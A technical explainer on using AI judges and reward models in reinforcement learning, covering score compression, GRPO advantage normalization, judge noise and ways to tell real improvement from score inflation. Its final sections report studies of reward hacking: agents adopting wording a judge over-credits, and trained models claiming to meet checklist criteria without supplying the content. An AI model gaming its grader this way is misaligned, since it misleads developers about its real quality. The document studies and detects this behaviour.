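Evidence isn't always enough to undo compression, though. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied a dementia test in which people draw a clock and an expert scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and gave GPT-5 each drawing with a description of all six levels. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. This compression doesn't show up in a common measure of accuracy, the share of scores within one point of the reference. GPT-5 reached 92% on that measure, about the same as an image model trained on such drawings (91%).

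Some of this pull towards the middle is unavoidable, since a drawing worth 0 can only get a score that is correct or too high. The trained image model is therefore a useful control. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower. GPT-5 does compress its scores, but less than its results alone suggest.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Adding thirty scored example drawings raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings worth 5 from 22% to 52%, but on those worth 0 only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed medical wording, which they suspected made the model cautious, but accuracy on drawings worth 5 then fell to 5%. They suggest that models learn to avoid extreme scores from training on human preferences, but they didn't test this.

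The evidence for an aversion to the ends of the scale includes GPT-5's use of the top score, which it gave to 26 drawings worth 4 but to only 22 worth 5. GPT-5 was clearly able to use that score, but the same numbers would appear if it couldn't tell a 4 from a 5. Rescaling can help a judge that orders the drawings correctly but avoids the ends of the scale, but it can't help one that doesn't see the difference between the drawings.

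### Compression that isn't there

Narrow scores can also be correct. In Rilke and Sliwka's last experiment, GPT-5-mini estimated how well people had done on ten pages of a typing task from their result on one page and the average across all workers, which was 42.5%. The model's estimate rose by only 0.525 points for each extra point on the page, so a worker who got 90% on the page received an estimate of about 67%. These estimates were almost exactly the best predictions available, even though they look compressed. A score of 90% on one page is usually partly luck, and the worker's other pages will tend to be worse.

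Reference scores contain luck too, which creates a trap for anyone who checks a judge against them. Suppose the reference scores come from one rater and have a reliability of 0.6, so that 60% of their variation reflects real differences in quality. If an answer's reference score is $x$ and the average is $\mu$, its expected true quality $q$ is

$$E[q \mid x] = \mu + 0.6\,(x - \mu)$$

An answer that the rater scored 10 points above average is therefore, on average, only 6 points above it, and the other 4 points are the rater's error. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A perfect judge would score such answers 6 points above average, so it would look 4 points too severe on them, and it would look 4 points too lenient on answers that the rater scored 10 points below average. The slope of its scores against the rater's would be 0.6, although it hasn't compressed anything.

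A second rater who scores the same answers independently solves the problem. The developer uses rater 1's scores only to sort the answers into groups, and then compares the judge with rater 2:

| Average distance from the overall mean | Rater 1 scored 10 above | Rater 1 scored 10 below |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | +6 | −6 |
| Rater 2 | +6 | −6 |
| Perfect judge | +6 | −6 |
| Judge that halves every difference | +3 | −3 |

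Some answers are in the top group because rater 1 happened to score them too high, but rater 2 had no reason to make the same errors. Rater 2's scores for that group therefore fall back to +6, matching the perfect judge's, so the perfect judge no longer looks too severe. The judge that halves every difference still scores the top group 3 points below rater 2 and the bottom group 3 points above, so the comparison still detects real compression. Sunkavalli used this method and found real compression on two of four sets of school essays.

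The method assumes that the two raters' errors are independent. If both raters overrate long answers, the extra points look like quality, and a judge that ignores length will seem to compress scores.

With two raters, a developer can also correct a slope that has already been measured. On essays by English learners, Rao and Callison-Burch found slopes between 0.29 and 0.44 for five judges, using the average of two raters as the reference. The slope of one rater's scores on the other's was 0.50, which is roughly the reliability of a single rating. By a standard formula, the average of two such ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, so even a perfect judge would have a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives 0.43 to 0.66. By this rough estimate, noise in the reference explains part of the apparent compression, but the judges still shrank real differences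 by a third to more than half.

### What stretching the scale can restore

Once a developer knows that compression is real, the obvious repair is to stretch the scores. If answers worth 3, 6 and 9 get 7, 8 and 9, the formula

$$s' = 3s - 18$$

turns the scores back into 3, 6 and 9. It is useful in the same cases as a linear correction fitted to anchors.

But the formula triples the noise along with the gaps between scores, so the scores are no more or less reliable than before. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best and worst answers are 2 points apart. After stretching, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the gap is 6 points, which is still four times the noise.

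Stretching scores can make them less accurate. The perfect judge in the example above has a slope of 0.6 on a noisy reference. If a developer mistook this for compression and divided every score's distance from the average by 0.6, an answer that belongs 6 points above average would move to 10 points above. With a noisy judge, the correction that minimizes error may have to pull scores towards the average, as GPT-5-mini did with the typing results.

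Using a single formula also means assuming that the judge compresses the whole scale evenly. GPT-5 made most of its errors at the two ends of the clock scale, so a formula that stretches scores enough to turn its 4s into 5s would also raise the scores of drawings that deserved a 4.

Stretching the scores cannot break ties, and group-relative training cannot learn to prefer one tied answer over another. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one both get an 8, the formula above gives both a 6. To separate them, the developer has to get more information from the judge, such as its token probabilities, further samples or a direct comparison of the two answers.

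## Converting scores into rewards

Tied scores are costly in group-relative training because the policy learns only from the differences between answers to the same prompt. For the same reason, some other rating errors do no harm at all. Which errors reach the policy depends on the formula that turns scores into advantages. In standard GRPO, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

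where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Programs usually add a tiny constant, such as 0.0001, to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the policy writes four answers with true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so an accurate judge gives the best answer an advantage of (8 − 5)/2.24, or 1.34. Other judges might score the same four answers differently:

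| Judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Two points too severe | 0, 2, 4, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Shrinks every gap to a quarter | 6.25, 6.75, 7.25, 7.75 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Shrinks the gaps and rounds | 6, 7, 7, 8 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Gives three answers the same score | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Gives every answer the same score | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

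The severe judge lowers every score and the average by the same two points, so the advantages stay the same. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding any constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages. Compressing all the scores evenly doesn't change them either, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the gaps between scores.

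Rounding makes compression harmful here. When the judge rounds the compressed scores to whole numbers, the two middle answers tie at 7, so neither has any effect. The answer worth 4 should have become less likely and the answer worth 6 more likely.

The group's overall quality also cancels out. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give the same advantages as 7, 7, 7 and 8, so training reinforces the best of four useless answers as strongly as the best of four good ones.

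Comparing answers within a group doesn't remove the effect of an evaluator's tastes, because they affect some answers more than others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured this on models that recommend films. Their data came from Reddit, where an average of five people replied to each request, mostly with different titles. The method they wanted to improve, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people and rewards the policy's eight candidate lists for containing that person's suggestions. Even though all eight lists were judged against the same suggestions, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, so each update depended far more on that choice than on how good the lists were.

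### Noise in a narrow range

Even without rounding, compression does harm if the judge's scores are noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). The true qualities in the example have a variance of 5, so an otherwise accurate judge has a reliability of 5/(5 + 0.25), or 0.95. Shrinking the gaps to a quarter of their size cuts the variance in quality scores to 0.31. If the noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.31/(0.31 + 0.25), or 0.56, and the chance that noise reverses the order of two neighbouring answers rises from about 0.2% to 24%.

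Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out what noise does to the sign of an advantage, which decides whether an answer becomes more or less likely. For an answer one standard deviation from the group's average, the chance of the correct sign is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where SNR is the variance of the true qualities divided by the variance of the noise, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors. With the accurate scale, SNR is 20 and the sign is almost always correct. With the compressed scale, SNR is 1.25 and the chance is 90%. Answers closer to the average do worse. The answer worth 6 would get a negative advantage 28% of the time.

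Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when scores are close together. With scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. It would get the same advantage with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10. If the extra point in the first group was due to chance, the policy gets the strongest possible push towards an answer that is no better than the others.

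Zheng's team measured judge noise on travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They took 60 plans and rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score, so it had no noise by the usual test. But reordering the travellers could raise a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. For medium-quality plans with eight travellers, the standard deviation of its scores across rewordings was about 1.3 points.

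The researchers attribute part of this to the judge changing how much weight it gives each traveller. They had the judge report a weight $w_i$ and a satisfaction score $\hat u_i$ for every traveller, and calculated how far each plan's total moved because of the weights:

$$\Delta R_w = \sum_i (w_i - \bar w_i)\,\hat u_i$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the traveller's average weight across the rewordings. Changing the weights makes no difference if everyone is equally happy with a plan, but it makes a large difference if one traveller loves it and another hates it.

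With eight travellers, the shift averaged 14% of the spread in scores, and it reached 38% in the worst twentieth of cases. Zheng and colleagues treat these figures as the share of the training signal that shifting weights can corrupt. That seems too strong, because the spread they divide by comes from rewordings of the same plan, not from competing plans. The figures better support the view that weights explain a small part of the judge's noise, which the researchers themselves estimate at 5% of the variance.

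Their remedy is to set the weights from the travellers' requirements before the judge receives any plan, and to score each traveller's satisfaction separately. A policy trained on this reward scored 7.07 for overall satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for one trained on a single overall score and 6.17 before reinforcement learning. This reward was also the only one of the four tested that made plans fairer than before. But it also includes software checks of facts and constraints, so the gains can't all be attributed to the fixed weights.

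### Judges that give everything top marks

In Li's film data, when rewards came from one person's suggestions, every list got the same score in 55% of the comparisons between lists, so the policy learned nothing from them. When rewards came from everyone's suggestions, this share fell to 12%.

Han and colleagues saw something similar with an AI judge. They trained one model to plan solutions to programming problems, while a second model, which never changed, wrote the code. The planner's reward was

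$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,S \times U$$

where $V$ is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, $S$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the plan, and $U$ is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate.

The researchers took $S$ from two sources. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which judged plans using a written rubric. It gave full marks to 573 of the 600 plans in a log. The other was a reward model they trained on groups of plans for the same problem. Each group had one sound plan and several deliberately flawed versions.

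| Reward for the planner | Average success on code tests |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 52.3% |
| With the AI judge's score | 51.5% |
| With the trained reward model's score | 54.9% |

The judge's score was almost always 1, so it gave the policy very little information about which plans were better. The groups' advantages came almost entirely from $V$ and $U$. The trained reward model separated plans much better. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, it gave sound reasoning an average score of 0.93 and flawed reasoning 0.27. Flaws that a developer inserts deliberately may be easier to detect than a policy's own mistakes, but the training result suggests that the model detected some of those mistakes too.

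The small gap between the judge and test results alone is weak evidence, because in the same experiments, changing how many times the second model ran to estimate $U$ moved the average by up to 1.7 points.

### Where severity still matters

Severity cancels out only if it is the same for every answer in the group. Suppose a judge who is two points too lenient scores the answers worth 2 and 4, and another who is two points too severe scores the answers worth 6 and 8. The scores are 4, 6, 4 and 6, and the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. Training then discourages the answer worth 6 and reinforces the one worth 4. A developer who uses several judges should have each judge score every answer in the group.

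Severity also matters when the reward depends on a fixed threshold. If scores of at least 6 receive a reward of 1, the accurate judge passes the two best answers. The judge who is two points too severe passes only the best, so the answer worth 6 gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of 1. A judge who is four points too lenient passes all four, so the group provides no training signal.

Thresholds can be less obvious in rewards built from checklists. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues set an answer's whole reward to zero if its score on any essential criterion is below 0.5. This prevents minor strengths from making up for a serious failure. But with a slightly stricter judge, an answer that is good in every other respect could receive no reward.

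Developers often add a judge's score to other rewards, such as a bonus for short answers. A constant offset in the judge's scores is still harmless, but their spread now determines how much they count relative to the other rewards. Suppose the answer worth 6 is short and earns a bonus of one point. With the accurate judge's scores, the answer worth 8 still wins by 8 to 7, but with the compressed scores, the short answer wins by 8.25 to 7.75. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on GRPO with several rewards, in which training concentrated too heavily on the rewards that varied most.

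Adding a quality score can also be worse than leaving it out. When Han's team rewarded planners with $0.5V + 0.5S$, the success rate was 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% for test results alone. Their full formula multiplies $S$ by $U$, so a plan that reads well but doesn't help the second model earns nothing for its style. With this multiplication, a judge's severity no longer cancels out, because a severe judge reduces the weight of the whole second term.

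An offset also matters when the judge scores only some of the answers. For example, a developer might assign a reward of 0 to answers that fail a test and have a judge score the rest. A lenient judge would then increase the reward for passing the test, and a judge severe enough to give passing answers a 0 would eliminate it.

### Reward models fitted to ratings

A developer can train a reward model to predict ratings directly by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's score. The rater's severity still affects these scores, unlike in Bradley-Terry training on pairs where the same rater judged both responses.

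If every rater is equally severe, the reward model's scores all shift by the same amount, and group-relative training removes the shift because it compares each answer only with others in its group. Severity causes problems when it is correlated with a feature of the answers. If a harsh rater happened to read most of the long answers and a generous one most of the short answers, the reward model would learn that long answers are worse. This bias wouldn't cancel in a group that contains both long and short answers. Assigning answers to raters at random prevents the correlation, and subtracting each rater's average score before training the reward model reduces the bias.

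With good data, regression can work as well as comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports results for both on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. A model fitted to helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The best Bradley-Terry version, which accounts for how strongly raters preferred one answer, scored 92.7. Training the regression model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7, which suggests that each kind of judgement contains information the other lacks. The differences are small, and the results don't show what would happen with raters who differed greatly in severity.

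Ranking accuracy isn't enough to make a reward model useful in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly during training. A reward model can rank four answers perfectly and still score them 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03. One that sometimes gets the order wrong but spreads the scores over several points may improve the policy faster.

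The spread of scores also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates a weak policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to a stronger policy's answers, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. This is a reason to test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train, not only on a public benchmark.

The proof applies to training that uses the reward without rescaling it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should weaken the effect, since it turns scores between 7.00 and 7.03 into full-sized advantages. But it would also amplify noise of a hundredth of a point. A wide spread doesn't guarantee fast learning either, because random scores can have a very wide spread.

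### Comparing the remedies

Ties and amplified noise call for different remedies, and some of the remedies for one make the other worse:

| Remedy | Effect on ties | Effect on noise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop tied groups | Replaces them with other groups | Can increase the share of groups that differ only by chance | More answers to generate |
| Finer scores | Breaks many of them | Can amplify it in close groups | Depends on the judge |
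| Batch-level scaling | None | Limits it in close groups | Real but small differences count for less |
| Repeated judging | Breaks some of them | Reduces it | More judge calls |

The benefit of dropping tied groups comes from replacing them in the batch with groups whose scores differ from one another. In Li's experiments, this tripled the time per training step and raised recall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Recall is the share of people's suggestions that appear in the policy's list of recommendations.

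Removing prompts before training takes less compute. Yu and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and kept only prompts where at least one answer completely failed an important criterion. One of their datasets shrank from 38,870 prompts to 9,551. The starting model's average reward was 0.42 on the prompts they kept, compared with 0.82 on the full set, so rewards had far more room to differ between answers. The filter is based on the starting model's answers, so new ties can appear as the model improves.

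With a noisy judge, dropping groups with tied scores can also select for noise. Suppose four answers all deserve a 7, but the judge has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving each one an 8. About 19% of such groups would have unequal scores. Training would use only those groups, where every difference in score comes from the judge's mistakes.

**Finer scores.** Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about heart disease. They designed two rewards that give partial credit, so that an answer meeting 17 of 18 criteria earns more than one meeting 16. They compared these with two simpler rewards on 500 test questions:

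| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.362 |
| Weighted share of criteria met | 0.396 |
| One overall score | 0.412 |
| Partial credit, "hybrid" formula | 0.498 |
| Partial credit, with a bonus for long checklists | 0.502 |

The researchers fault the single overall score because it loses detail. But the weighted share of criteria is also a fine-grained reward, and it did slightly worse than the overall score, so something else in the new formulas must have helped. The bonus for long checklists isn't an obvious explanation, because GRPO cancels out any factor that multiplies the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally. The bonus could help only if it also changed the relative rewards of those answers.

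Yu's team get finer differences by stretching the scores within each group. Their method targets criteria where nearly all scores are high. When a program compares a transcription with the correct text, for example, one mistake and ten mistakes can both score above 0.9. For each criterion, the method converts a score $s$ into

$$\tilde s = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

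where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The limits $\ell$ and $u$ depend on a threshold. If every answer is above it, the new scores run from 0.5 to 1, and if every answer is below it, they run from 0 to 0.5. If the group has answers on both sides, they run from 0 to 1.

With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.98 become 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 1. Scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.18 become 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Without the threshold, the best answer in the second group would get full credit even though it fails the criterion.

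If a reward were just one rescaled score, GRPO would cancel the stretching, as it cancels uniform compression. Stretching matters because the method adds several criteria together, and a criterion with unstretched scores between 0.90 and 0.98 would have little influence on the total. Stretching also amplifies noise, so it works better for criteria that a program can measure exactly than for ones that need a judge's opinion.

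Policies trained with the whole method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks than policies trained only on whether the final answer was right. The method also changed the criteria and how they were scored, so these comparisons don't show how much the stretching contributed.

Li and colleagues describe a risk with fine scores, which is that dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. Suppose 40 people answer a request for films, and the reward for naming a title is the share of them who suggested it. If only one of eight lists names a title that a single person suggested, that list gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get 0. After division by the standard deviation, its advantage is about 2.6. The advantage would be the same if all 40 people had suggested the title and the reward were 1.

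This problem is smaller with rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight with at least one of each, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division amplifies one group's advantages at most 1.51 times as much as another's. The 40-fold amplification is a worst case. One model's training did collapse with the fractional reward after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

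**Batch-level scaling.** A developer can limit this amplification by dividing by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 2, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 give the last answer an advantage of 0.38 instead of 1.73, while scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the best answer 1.5. The drawback is that compression no longer cancels out, so if a judge used a narrower range for poetry than for recipes, the policy would learn less from poetry, even if the judge ranked the poems perfectly.

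In Li's experiments with the smallest model, scaling by group gave slightly better recommendations than scaling by batch. The difference was about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points for rewards that used everyone's suggestions. For larger models, the choice of scaling made little difference. But those rewards came from matching film titles, which a program does almost without error. Scaling by batch should be more useful with a noisy judge, because a small difference within a group is then more likely to be chance.

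**Repeated judging.** Averaging four scores for each answer cuts the noise variance in the compressed example from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises reliability from 0.56 to 0.83. It can also break ties if the judge's scores vary from one call to the next. Repetition is useless when the judge gives the same answer the same score each time, as Gemini did with identical travel plans. A developer would then have to score several rewordings of each answer or use different judges.

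Using different judges also averages out their tastes. Li's team tested the equivalent for film recommendations by rewarding a list for any title that anyone had suggested in reply to the request. In ten combinations of model and dataset, this method needed 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the quality that Rank-GRPO reached in 2,000. Removing the noise mainly made training faster, since the final results were much closer when both methods ran until they stopped improving. For the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the remaining differences of about 0.1 percentage points could easily be chance.

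Counting a title if even one person suggested it makes sense for films, where an unusual suggestion isn't a mistake. It would be a bad rule for grades, because an answer with a dangerous error could earn full reward if just one rater missed it. The benefit didn't depend on that rule, since averaging over everyone's suggestions worked equally well on the smallest model. This suggests that developers with several evaluators should average the evaluators' scores for each answer before calculating the advantages.

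## Telling real improvement from score inflation

Averaging several evaluators makes the reward steadier, but it doesn't show whether training is working. Training pushes the policy towards higher scores, so the average tends to rise whether or not the answers get better.

### Three reasons why grades rise

Suppose the average grade goes from 6 to 8 during a training run. The answers may have improved, the evaluator may have become more generous, or the policy may have learned to produce something that the evaluator over-credits. In the measurement model, noise averages out over many answers, so the change in the average score is the sum of the changes in quality, severity and taste:

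$$\Delta \bar x = \Delta \bar q + \Delta \bar s + \Delta \bar d$$

Two further measurements separate the causes. The evaluator can regrade outputs from the start of the run, and a trusted reference can grade the new outputs.

| Cause of the rise | Evaluator's new grades for old outputs | Trusted grades for new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Unchanged | Higher |
| More generous evaluator | Higher | Unchanged |
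| Policy produces what the evaluator over-credits | Unchanged | Unchanged or lower |

In real training runs, scores usually rise for several reasons at once. If the average score rises from 6 to 8, and the evaluator gives the old outputs an average of 6.4 when it grades them again, more lenient grading explains 0.4 of the two-point rise. If the trusted reference scores the new outputs 1 point higher than the old ones, better quality explains 1 point. The remaining 0.6 comes from features that the evaluator rewards but that don't improve quality.

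This third part can account for almost all of a score gain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its scores from an AI judge. In one case, the new instructions made the agent use wording that the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the agent's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. The paper shows that such inflation happens, but it can't establish how common it is because it is a single-author field report on small sets of cases.

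### The best-scoring answer is partly the luckiest

Scores can also be misleading when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality and the evaluator's noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.41. With normal distributions, the highest of 16 values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above average. But only half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the scores have a reliability of 0.5. By regression to the mean, only half of the winner's lead, or 1.25 points, reflects higher quality on average.

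The highest-scoring answer is 2.5 points above average, but 1.25 of those points are luck. If the evaluator grades it again, the new noise averages zero, so the expected new score is 1.25 points above average, which makes it an unbiased estimate of the gain. Averaging four scores for each answer before choosing also helps. The chosen answer then scores about 2.0 points above average, and about 1.6 of those points are real improvement.

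With this kind of noise, choosing from more answers inflates the score further but still improves the answer chosen. The best-scoring of 256 answers scores about 4.0 points above average and is actually about 2.0 points better than average. Its score therefore overstates the improvement by about 2.0 points, compared with 1.25 for the best-scoring of 16, but it is still the better answer of the two.

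The same thing happens when developers choose among judges or judge prompts. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories, where it matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. Most of the additional reference scores came from a model rather than engineers, which may explain some of the drop.

### When stronger optimization makes answers worse

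In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published experiments in which quality did eventually fall. A large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "true" scores, while the policy was optimized against an imperfect reward model, the proxy. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ with the KL divergence:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

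$K$, the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point, is 0 if the policy hasn't changed and about 1.8 for picking the best of 16 answers, by the usual formula. As $K$ grew, the true score first rose roughly with $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell, although optimization was still pushing the policy towards higher proxy scores. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

Evenly spread noise doesn't produce such a decline, but errors among the highest-scoring answers do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the policy that best balances reward $r$ against the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

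$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers rises from 10% to 63% of the policy's output. Grading mistakes on these answers therefore matter far more than mistakes on low-scoring ones, which the policy now rarely writes.

True quality can rise and then fall while the average score keeps rising. Suppose 100 possible answers have true qualities from 1 to 100, and the evaluator ranks the worst 70 correctly and the best 30 above them, but in reverse order. A policy that picks any answer at random has an average true quality of 50.5. Picking at random from the 30 highest-scoring answers raises that average to 85.5, but picking from the five highest-scoring answers lowers it to 73, because their true qualities are only 71 to 75.

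Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen3 model on checklist rewards. GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and later compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger Qwen3 model. In longer training runs on health and finance questions, the win rates and professional benchmark scores of models trained on the initial checklists peaked early and then fell quickly.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 refine the checklists by looking for differences between pairs of very good answers. With four varied pairs per prompt, the win rate after ordinary training rose from 21.7% to 34.4% on health and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance. The decline still occurred in the longer runs, but it began much later.

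Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the checklists agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The initial checklists agreed 66.2% of the time for weak answers but only 40.3% for strong ones. The versions refined with four pairs agreed 47.9% to 49.2% of the time for strong answers. These figures count ties as mistakes, so a result below 50% doesn't mean the checklists were worse than guessing. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and chose the winners, the win rates may overstate how well the method works. The fall in benchmark scores is stronger evidence of over-optimization, because experts wrote the criteria for those tests.

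How far a developer can safely push depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published a formula for this in September 2026. In simplified form, the largest possible gain in true quality is about

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, $\log(pM)$ is 6.9, so moving the policy beyond $K$ = 6.9 can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that figure to 9.2, but the largest possible gain would grow by only 15%.

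The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

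The law is only a rough guide to when to stop. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak from the true scores, which a developer doesn't have.

### Grading the same run with a second judge

A second judge is the most practical substitute for true scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, used one at LinkedIn, where they trained a small model to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. Qwen3-8B supplied the rewards, and Llama 3.3 70B graded the finished policies. The team compared GRPO with three other training algorithms:

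| Training run | Gain according to the training judge | Gain according to the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule against copying | +0.265 | +0.111 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.242 | +0.107 |
| RLOO | +0.243 | +0.093 |
| PPO | +0.107 | +0.017 |
| GRPO without the rule | +0.092 | −0.036 |

The rule was a short program that gave the lowest possible reward to queries that copied phrases from the profile. Without it, scores from the training judge rose while scores from the independent judge fell slightly. Liu and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.03 as ties, so the drop was barely large enough to count as a decline.

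The paper concludes that the training judge exaggerated the best run's gain by a factor of 2.4. The true factor could be quite different, because the judges also used different rubrics and graded different numbers of queries. The starting model scored 0.595 with Llama but only 0.282 with Qwen, which left less room for improvement on Llama's scale if both scales end at 1. In that case, the best run closed 27% of the remaining distance on Llama's scale and 37% on Qwen's, a ratio of about 1.4. The change of sign in the last row is better evidence of inflation than the factor of 2.4, because stretching a scale can't turn a gain into a loss.

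In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar gap on a smaller scale. They trained a Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash checking its answers against expert-written criteria. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the starting and trained models, the gain was 0.023. A gain that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if training had no effect.

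The second figure doesn't show that Gemini's preferences inflated the first, because the researchers generated new answers for GPT-5.4-mini to grade, so both the answers and the judge changed. They also saved ten checkpoints of the policy during training and reported the one that scored highest on the same 81 prompts. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If ten checkpoints were no better than the starting model and had independent errors of that size, the best one would still appear to be about 0.026 better. Errors in neighbouring checkpoints are probably correlated, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but it could still be a substantial part of the 0.039. The researchers acknowledge both problems and call the result inconclusive.

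A second experiment in *Autorubric* revised a model's instructions instead of training it. A small Llama model reviewed ten scientific papers, and another model rewrote its instructions based on the criteria its reviews had failed. Gemini scored the reviews at 0.47 before the rewrite and 0.85 after, slightly above reviews written with an expert's instructions (0.82). GPT-5.4-mini, which graded freshly written reviews, scored them at 0.58 before and 0.74 after, below the expert version (0.78). Scores rose under both judges, but the two judges ranked the new and expert instructions differently, and ten papers are too few to reliably tell which is better.

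A developer may not need another model to detect inflated scores. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for training on checklist rewards. In the first, the model imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the checklist. In the second, called distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's word probabilities at each step. Qwen3-32B then supplied the rewards for both.

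On science questions, the model that had imitated complete answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without providing the required content. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such claims, compared with 1.7% for the distilled model. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for claims alone. The imitating model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

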